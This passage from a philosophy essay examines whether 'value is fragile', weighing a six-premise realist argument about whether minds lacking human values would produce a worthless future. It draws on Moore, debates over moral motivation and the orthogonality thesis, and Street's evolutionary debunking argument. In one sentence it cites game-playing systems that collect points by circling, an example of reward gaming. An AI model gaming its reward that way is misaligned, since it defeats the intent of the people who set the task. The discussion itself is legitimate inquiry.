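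Tarsney and Thomas's theorems do not apply to the Saturation View, because their proofs describe a world only by how many individuals it has at each level of welfare. The proofs do not represent types of life, so a varied population and a population of copies with the same welfare levels count as the same population. If the theorems did extend to theories that value variety, a future would behave like a collection in practice, and endless repetition might not reduce its value. Tarsney and Thomas leave a wider range of theories for later work.

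Under the Saturation View's formula, a background population has no effect if its types are far enough from ours, because the values of two populations that reach no common types add up. It matters a great deal if it contains many lives like ours. Suppose two distant types already have an intensity of 1,000 each, and we can add two lives with an intensity of 1 each. Putting both in one type adds 99.9 percent as much value as putting one in each. Without the background, it would add two thirds as much. A large background that is already varied therefore removes most of the reason to make a small addition varied. If one type is common and the other is empty, the reason to add something different becomes much stronger, since a life of the empty type adds 0.5 and a life of the common type adds about a millionth.

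In an infinite universe, every type of experience might already exist infinitely many times. On the simplest version of the Saturation View, nothing we added would make such a universe any better. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objects that, on this view, murder would make no difference either. MacAskill acknowledges that we may well live in such a universe. He leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, so that each further good life would still be an infinitely small improvement. In a universe already full of every type of experience, the difference in value between a future of endless variety and one of endless repetition would also be infinitely small.

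## Whether fragility follows on realist premises

A realist can try to argue for the fragility thesis without saying that human minds make things good. The argument needs six premises:

1. What is good does not depend on anyone's attitudes.
2. Great goods are organic unities.
3. Some of their ingredients are essential.
4. If an essential ingredient went missing, the loss would run through the whole future.
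5. No other whole of comparable worth would take the place of the lost goods.
6. Minds without human values would not supply the ingredient.

Premises 1 to 5 imply that a future without the ingredient would be worth almost nothing. Together with premise 6, they imply Yudkowsky's conclusion that a future controlled by minds without human values would be worth almost nothing.

Philosophers dispute whether there are organic unities, but the argument could be made without them, because a complete state can lose nearly all its value even if values simply add up. The claim that some ingredients are essential depends on judgments about cases, which are firmer for consciousness and emotion than for novelty. The claim about the whole future holds only if the ingredient would be missing nearly everywhere, or if a future's value depends heavily on how its states are related.

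### Whether something else could take its place

We need premise 5 because a future that lost an essential ingredient would probably differ in many other ways too. The time and resources that would have gone into the lost goods would go into something else. Suppose the goods we know would make a future worth 100, and that without emotion they would be worth 1. The total is then 1 if everything else in that future is worthless, but 81 if everything else is worth 80. In the second case, the total falls by less than a fifth, even though the goods we know have lost almost all their value.

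Moore took this possibility seriously because of his principle of organic unities. In section 111 of *The Ideal*, he notes that a whole containing every good thing would have the greatest possible sum of value in its parts. But the value of a whole need not equal that sum, so another whole that leaves out some of these goods might be better. For all we know, the best whole leaves out every good we are acquainted with and consists entirely of qualities we cannot imagine.

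Moore adds that we can compare the values of things only when we have them before our minds. So nobody is entitled to assert that something unimaginable would be better than the goods we know, or to deny that it might be. We have to look for the best whole made of things we know, and we can claim only that it is better than any proposed rival.

In section 123, Moore applies this to a world without matter. Some idealist philosophers believed that a perfect existence would be purely spiritual, and Moore agrees that any great good must be mental. But when we enjoy a landscape, part of what is good is our awareness of its colours and other material qualities. These qualities may be worthless in themselves, yet if we take them away, what remains is not the thing we knew to be good "but something else". A world without material qualities would therefore lack many, and perhaps all, of the things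 we know most certainly to be great goods.

Moore does not conclude that such a world would be worthless. He says it is "utterly untrue" that a thing can keep its value while losing some of its qualities, but adds that the changed thing may be worth as much as the original, or more. He allows that a purely spiritual good might be the best of all single things, but objects to the idealists that adding an appreciation of material qualities would make it better still. He therefore thinks their ideal falls short of the best, though it could still be excellent.

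Moore puts the burden of proof on anyone who prefers a world without the goods we know. They would have to show that keeping these goods would damage some larger whole by more than the goods are worth, and he says nobody has ever tried to. If he is right, we have no reason to give up beauty and affection in the hope of something better.

This is good advice about what to aim at, but it gives little support to premise 5. Moore asks whether a world without the goods we know would be better than one with them, while premise 5 is false even if the replacement is only about as good. He also says we are not entitled to deny that an unimaginable replacement would be better, but anyone who claims that a future without the goods we know would contain almost nothing of worth has to deny it.

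Suppose a future without the goods we know is worth 100 if it contains some unfamiliar good and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is below 1 only if the chance of the unfamiliar good is below 1 percent. Moore gives us no way to estimate that chance, and it would be odd to share his agnosticism yet be confident that the chance is so low.

Premise 5 is easier to defend when we know what the future would contain. We can imagine a universe full of paperclips, or one experience replayed forever, and judge it. If we know only that strange minds are in control, we have nothing definite to judge. *Value is Fragile* tries to address this by predicting that such a future would be dull, not "magically, delightfully incomprehensible". But that prediction is about what other minds would make, so the case for premise 5 depends partly on the same facts about those minds as premise 6 does.

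Premise 5 would also be secure if the missing ingredient were necessary for every good. Moore suggested in *Ethics* that nothing is good unless it includes some feeling and some other form of consciousness. If so, nothing in a future without consciousness could make up for the goods it had lost. But novelty may be essential to only some goods, such as discovery, so a future without novelty might be full of other goods, including some we have never thought of.

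### Knowing what is good and caring about it

If value doesn't depend on our attitudes, a mind with no human ancestry might discover what is good. But that discovery would lead it to supply the missing ingredient only if it also cared enough about what is good to act on it.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that objective values, if there were any, would guarantee all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes his argument, which takes Plato's Form of the Good as its model. Plato's philosopher-kings can be trusted with unchecked power because anyone who knows the Good pursues it, whatever else they want. Mackie found such values too strange to believe in. If he was right about what realism involves, any mind clever enough to learn what is good would try to bring it about, and premise 6 would be false of such minds.

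Realists do not have to accept Mackie's description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers all reject the idea that grasping what morality requires must override every other motive. Someone may recognise a moral fact but be too weak-willed to act on it, or have a psychological makeup that blocks its influence.

Philosophers disagree about a weaker connection, between moral judgment and motivation. Internalists about moral judgment think that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must be at least slightly motivated to do it. Externalists think that moral judgments usually motivate people only because of other facts about them, such as their sympathy or their desire to be moral.

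Michael Smith defends internalism by pointing out how reliably motives follow judgments. Suppose a woman who protests outside abortion clinics becomes convinced that abortion is permissible. We would expect her to stop protesting, and Smith thinks the best explanation lies in the nature of moral judgment. Externalists reply that a general desire to do what is right would explain the change equally well. They can also point to someone who has helped the sick and poor for twenty years and feels she has done enough. She may still judge that she ought to continue, but no longer be motivated to.

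There are realists on both sides, and some take positions in between. The last column of the table shows what each view implies for a mind that has learned what is good but has none of the usual human desires.

| What moves a person to act morally | Defender | What to expect of the mind |
|---|---|---|
| Moral belief by itself | Dancy | Some motivation, which other aims may outweigh |
| Moral belief, in anyone who is practically rational | Smith | Some motivation, if the mind is rational in this sense |
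| Moral belief, which can motivate by itself but may fail to | Russ Shafer-Landau | Possibly some motivation, but no guarantee |
| Moral belief together with a suitable desire | David Brink | None, unless the mind happens to have such a desire |

Even Dancy's view does not refute premise 6, because a mind could be moved slightly by the value of novelty and much more by something else. On Brink's view, premise 6 could be true of minds that know everything about value. Brink thinks moral motivation may be widespread among people because sympathy is a deep feature of human psychology, and a mind of another kind might have no sympathy.

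Olle Häggström has argued that certain popular views together imply that a superintelligence, a mind vastly more capable than ours, would be moral. If there are knowable objective moral truths, a superintelligence would know them, and if internalism is true, it would be motivated to follow them. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 percent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism. They were more evenly divided on internalism, with 41 percent for it and 45 percent for externalism.

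Dung replies that even strong internalism does not imply what Häggström needs. Internalists accept that a professor could write excellent papers on ethics without caring at all about being moral. They say only that the professor isn't making genuine moral judgments. They can say the same of a superintelligence that announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, which Dung says is not comforting.

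This reply works if internalism is only a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. It is weaker against philosophers such as John McDowell, who think that a complete understanding of how to live would move a person to act well. On that view, the indifferent professor has failed to understand something. Nick Bostrom answers, in a passage quoted in *the domain of orthogonality*, that even if everyone who fully comprehended the moral facts had to act on them, a mind might lack some faculty needed for full comprehension and still be superb at achieving its aims. For example, a paperclip maker has no obvious need to understand friendship the way a friend does.

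Peter Railton makes a different, partly empirical suggestion. He thinks learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features may depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, a highly capable mind would tend to acquire some moral sensitivity as it learned. Dung answers that being able to reason about morality is different from having moral goals, and notes that people have trained game-playing systems that skilfully collect points by going round in circles. But Dung accepts that we do not yet know whether a mind could learn a very wide range of real-world tasks with almost any goal. If it could not, premise 6 might be false for reasons that have little to do with the debate between internalists and externalists.

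### Human beings might not supply it either

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) asks whether people with power would come to know what is good and act on it. If internalism is true, they might avoid learning moral facts that would move them to act against their own interests, as some people avoid being lectured about giving to charity. If externalism is true, a whole society might agree on the correct moral view and not act on it. Either way, the essay suggests that if realism is true, the correct view would probably strike most people as very weird, even alien.

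A realist who wants to reach Yudkowsky's conclusion faces a serious difficulty. If what is good doesn't depend on human attitudes, we can't assume that human values include everything a good future needs. Our descendants might leave out an ingredient for the same reasons other minds would.

Subjectivists can connect value with motivation more easily than realists, because they think that what is good for the world depends on what people already care about, or would care about after reflection. But they have more trouble explaining why different people should end up caring about the same things. As Forethought points out, even two people who became classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best and how to produce them. Carlsmith makes a similar point about Yudkowsky's picture, on which small differences in values can lead to worthless futures. If that is right, and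 reflection does not make people's values converge, many human beings would be as dangerous to one another's values as a paperclip-maximizing AI would be.

An ingredient could also survive if most minds did not care about it. Forethought describes a future in which most people want a pleasant, familiar society, while a smaller group wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. The first group could take the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies within reach, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Forethought also considers cases in which as few as one person in a million is motivated by the correct view. If trade worked this well, a mind that did not care about novelty might still allow it in exchange for something else. Premise 6 therefore also has to rule out the ingredient being supplied through bargains with a minority.

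Considerations like these led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from less than 1 percent of what it could be to between 5 and 10 percent. The new estimate is still very pessimistic, but it does not fit the claim that almost all value will be lost.

### Holism without realism

The argument depends less on Premise 1 than one might expect. On the simplest form of subjectivism that Forethought discusses, one outcome is better than another from your point of view if and only if you prefer it. This doesn't restrict what you can prefer, and people can have preferences about wholes, as when someone loves a chord without caring for any of its notes.

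Suppose a woman cares, for its own sake, about people making real discoveries and enjoying them. She would be equally happy with a 1 percent chance of both, and otherwise neither, as with a guarantee of the enjoyment without the discoveries. She feels the same about guaranteed discoveries that nobody enjoys. If having neither is worth 0 and having both is worth 100, the enjoyment and the discoveries are each worth 1 alone. A subjectivist who accepts her preferences as the standard of value has to say that the combination is an organic unity, and that losing either ingredient would destroy nearly all of its value.

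Realists can also reject organic unities. A hedonist, for example, may believe that pleasure is good whatever anyone thinks of it and that its value is additive. Realism and subjectivism are therefore each compatible with either holism or an additive theory. Being convinced that many goods are organic unities would give us no reason to prefer realism, since a subjectivist could explain this by saying that human preferences have the same structure.

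Realism and subjectivism differ when attitudes change. Suppose engineers alter everyone so that they are perfectly content to repeat one experience forever. A subjectivist who judges the result by the new attitudes will say that nothing of value is missing. One who judges it by our present attitudes can still say that the future is nearly worthless, but has to explain why our attitudes should settle the matter rather than theirs. A realist who thinks novelty is essential can say that both groups might have been wrong, and that altering people's tastes could not make repetition any better. If Premise 1 is true, then, people can't make a bad future good just by learning to like it, but the premise doesn't explain why that future would be bad.

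### Whether these judgments only record human psychology

When Moore asks whether a deluded life is worse than one in contact with reality, he says that "the sole decision must rest with our reflective judgment". A critic may reply that this judgment shows only what creatures like us happen to care about.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, develops this objection. She directs it at anyone who thinks that some truths about value are independent even of the attitudes we would have after reflection. She argues that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often feel called upon to kill offspring that were not their own, and females might not hold it against them. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might think our own survival mattered only when it was useful to the community.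 Our beliefs after reflection would presumably have been different too.

A realist has to say how these evolutionary influences are related to the truth about value. If they are unrelated, Street says, we are like people who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. Careful thought would not correct our judgments about value, because we can test them only against other such judgments, which selection has also influenced.

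The realist may say instead that selection helped our ancestors recognise the truth. Derek Parfit suggested that humans were selected for their ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs were selected for speed. Street thinks a simpler explanation is that believing we should help those who help us led our ancestors to cooperate, which helped them survive and reproduce. The belief would have had these effects whether or not it was true, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface without representing anything about value.

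Yudkowsky's evolutionary explanation of boredom has the same form, and it doesn't require novelty to be good. This isn't a problem for Yudkowsky, because he thinks human psychology determines what we mean by "good". But a realist who uses his explanation to support premise 6 weakens the case for premise 3. If our love of novelty is an evolutionary accident, other minds may well lack it, but we also have less reason to treat it as evidence about what a good future needs.

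A realist could defend the claim that evolution tracked the truth. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to this claim fail. If he is right, our judgments about essential ingredients may be reliable. But if recognising what is good helped our ancestors survive, it might help other evolved creatures too, making them more likely to know which ingredients a good future needs. The realist could still defend premise 6 by adopting externalism and saying that other minds might know this without caring, in which case human beings would be unusual in what motivates them.

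Another response is that many of Moore's judgments have no obvious connection with survival. It is hard to see how our ancestors would have had more children by thinking that someone who hears every note of a symphony but misses the melody has missed what matters. This is a fair point about the details of Moore's list, but Street's claim is that selection shaped our basic tendencies, which in turn influenced our more sophisticated judgments. A judgment could also come from culture and still be mistaken. Moore's high regard for art and friendship, for example, may partly reflect the influence of his friends in Cambridge.

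Realists can also point out that we cannot test our eyesight without relying on some of our senses, yet we do not conclude that there is no visible world. But the best explanation of why eyesight helped our ancestors is that it was accurate. Someone who misjudged the position of a cliff might fall off it, whereas someone who was wrong about the intrinsic value of novelty would not suffer similarly. Yudkowsky similarly says, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions but does not correct a mind's ultimate goals. A realist who accepts this contrast needs some other account of how we know what is good.

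Agreement among very different minds would be some evidence that their judgments were not just products of their separate histories. If aliens who had evolved independently also thought that discoveries nobody experiences are worthless, a realist would have more reason to believe it. But the same agreement would suggest that minds without human ancestry can care about consciousness, which would count against premise 6. We do not yet know how far even human beings would agree. Carlsmith calls the assumption that human values would converge closely on reflection suspiciously convenient, and says that nobody has yet defended it.

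### Whether realists should expect something simpler

Toby Ord thought that realism fits better with simple theories of value than with long lists of separate goods. Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* gives an argument that partly supports him. Suppose we believe that ten kinds of action are wrong, including injuring people and breaking promises. If each were wrong for its own reason, there would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of right and wrong. If a single feature made all wrong actions wrong, and there were 50 features it might be, there would be only 50 combinations. If all the combinations on each theory are equally likely, the one we find is about 20 times as likely on the simple theory.

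This advantage is not decisive. Zhao notes that it also matters how plausible a simple theory was to begin with, and how much we trust the judgments that conflict with it. W. D. Ross was very confident in ordinary moral judgments and accepted several basic duties. Michael Huemer thinks that bias and the way people describe a case often distort such judgments, so he is more willing to revise them.

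The same reasoning applies to hedonism, which conflicts with two of the judgments behind the fragility thesis: that endless repetition is nearly worthless and that contact with reality matters for its own sake. Suppose we start with equal confidence in hedonism and in a more complicated theory that agrees with both judgments, and that simplicity then favours hedonism by 20 to 1. Whether we should still favour hedonism after considering the two judgments depends on how much we trust them.

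| How reliable the two judgments are | Better-supported theory | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each 90 percent reliable, with independent errors | The complicated theory | 4 to 1 |
| Each 70 percent reliable, with independent errors | Hedonism | 4 to 1 |
| 90 percent reliable, but both right or both wrong together | Hedonism | 2 to 1 |

Street's argument is relevant to the last two rows. If evolution makes our judgments about value less reliable, or if several of them come from the same evolved tendency, they provide less evidence against a simple theory than they seem to.

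The argument from simplicity does not depend on premise 1, though. Zhao's definition of realism covers anyone who believes in moral truths in a demanding sense, even if those truths depend on minds, so some subjectivists could use the same argument. They would have a stronger reason to expect a complicated answer, because human psychology is complicated. Realists who think moral truths are independent of minds and part of the natural world (naturalists) tend to expect simplicity. Moore was not a naturalist, and Zhao thinks non-naturalists have less reason to expect it.

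Moore expected the best state of things to be complicated. In *The Ideal*, he says there are so many great goods that a whole containing all of them would be vastly complex. He complains that philosophers usually look for the single best thing and overlook that two great goods together may be decidedly better than either alone. As a result, he says, they leave great goods out of their ideals without showing that the omission improves anything. Moore's complaint is a reason to want a varied future, but it doesn't show that a simpler one would be nearly worthless.

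Even hedonism would not make value entirely safe, because value would still require consciousness, though not novelty or contact with reality.

### What follows without premise 6

If premises 1 to 5 are true, a future that lacks the essential ingredient is worth almost nothing, no matter who controls it or how satisfied they are with it. This conclusion would not apply to a civilization of aliens or machines that kept the ingredient. We also cannot infer from it how likely the loss is.

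The claim that value is fragile is most plausible for consciousness. If every good thing requires consciousness, nothing of comparable worth could replace the goods lost without it. For novelty, a realist has to show both that the goods we know would lose most of their value without it and that no other goods would make up for the loss. Moore's work gives little support to either claim.

We need premise 6 to conclude that minds without human values would produce a nearly worthless future. Whether the premise is true depends on what such minds could learn about value, whether that knowledge would motivate them, and what else they might want or be willing to trade. A realist can think they would remain indifferent, but realism doesn't guarantee it.

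Even with all six premises, the argument shows only that a good future needs minds with human values, not that such minds would be enough. To conclude that keeping humans in control would lead to a good future, we would also have to assume that they would recognise the essential ingredients and choose to preserve them.
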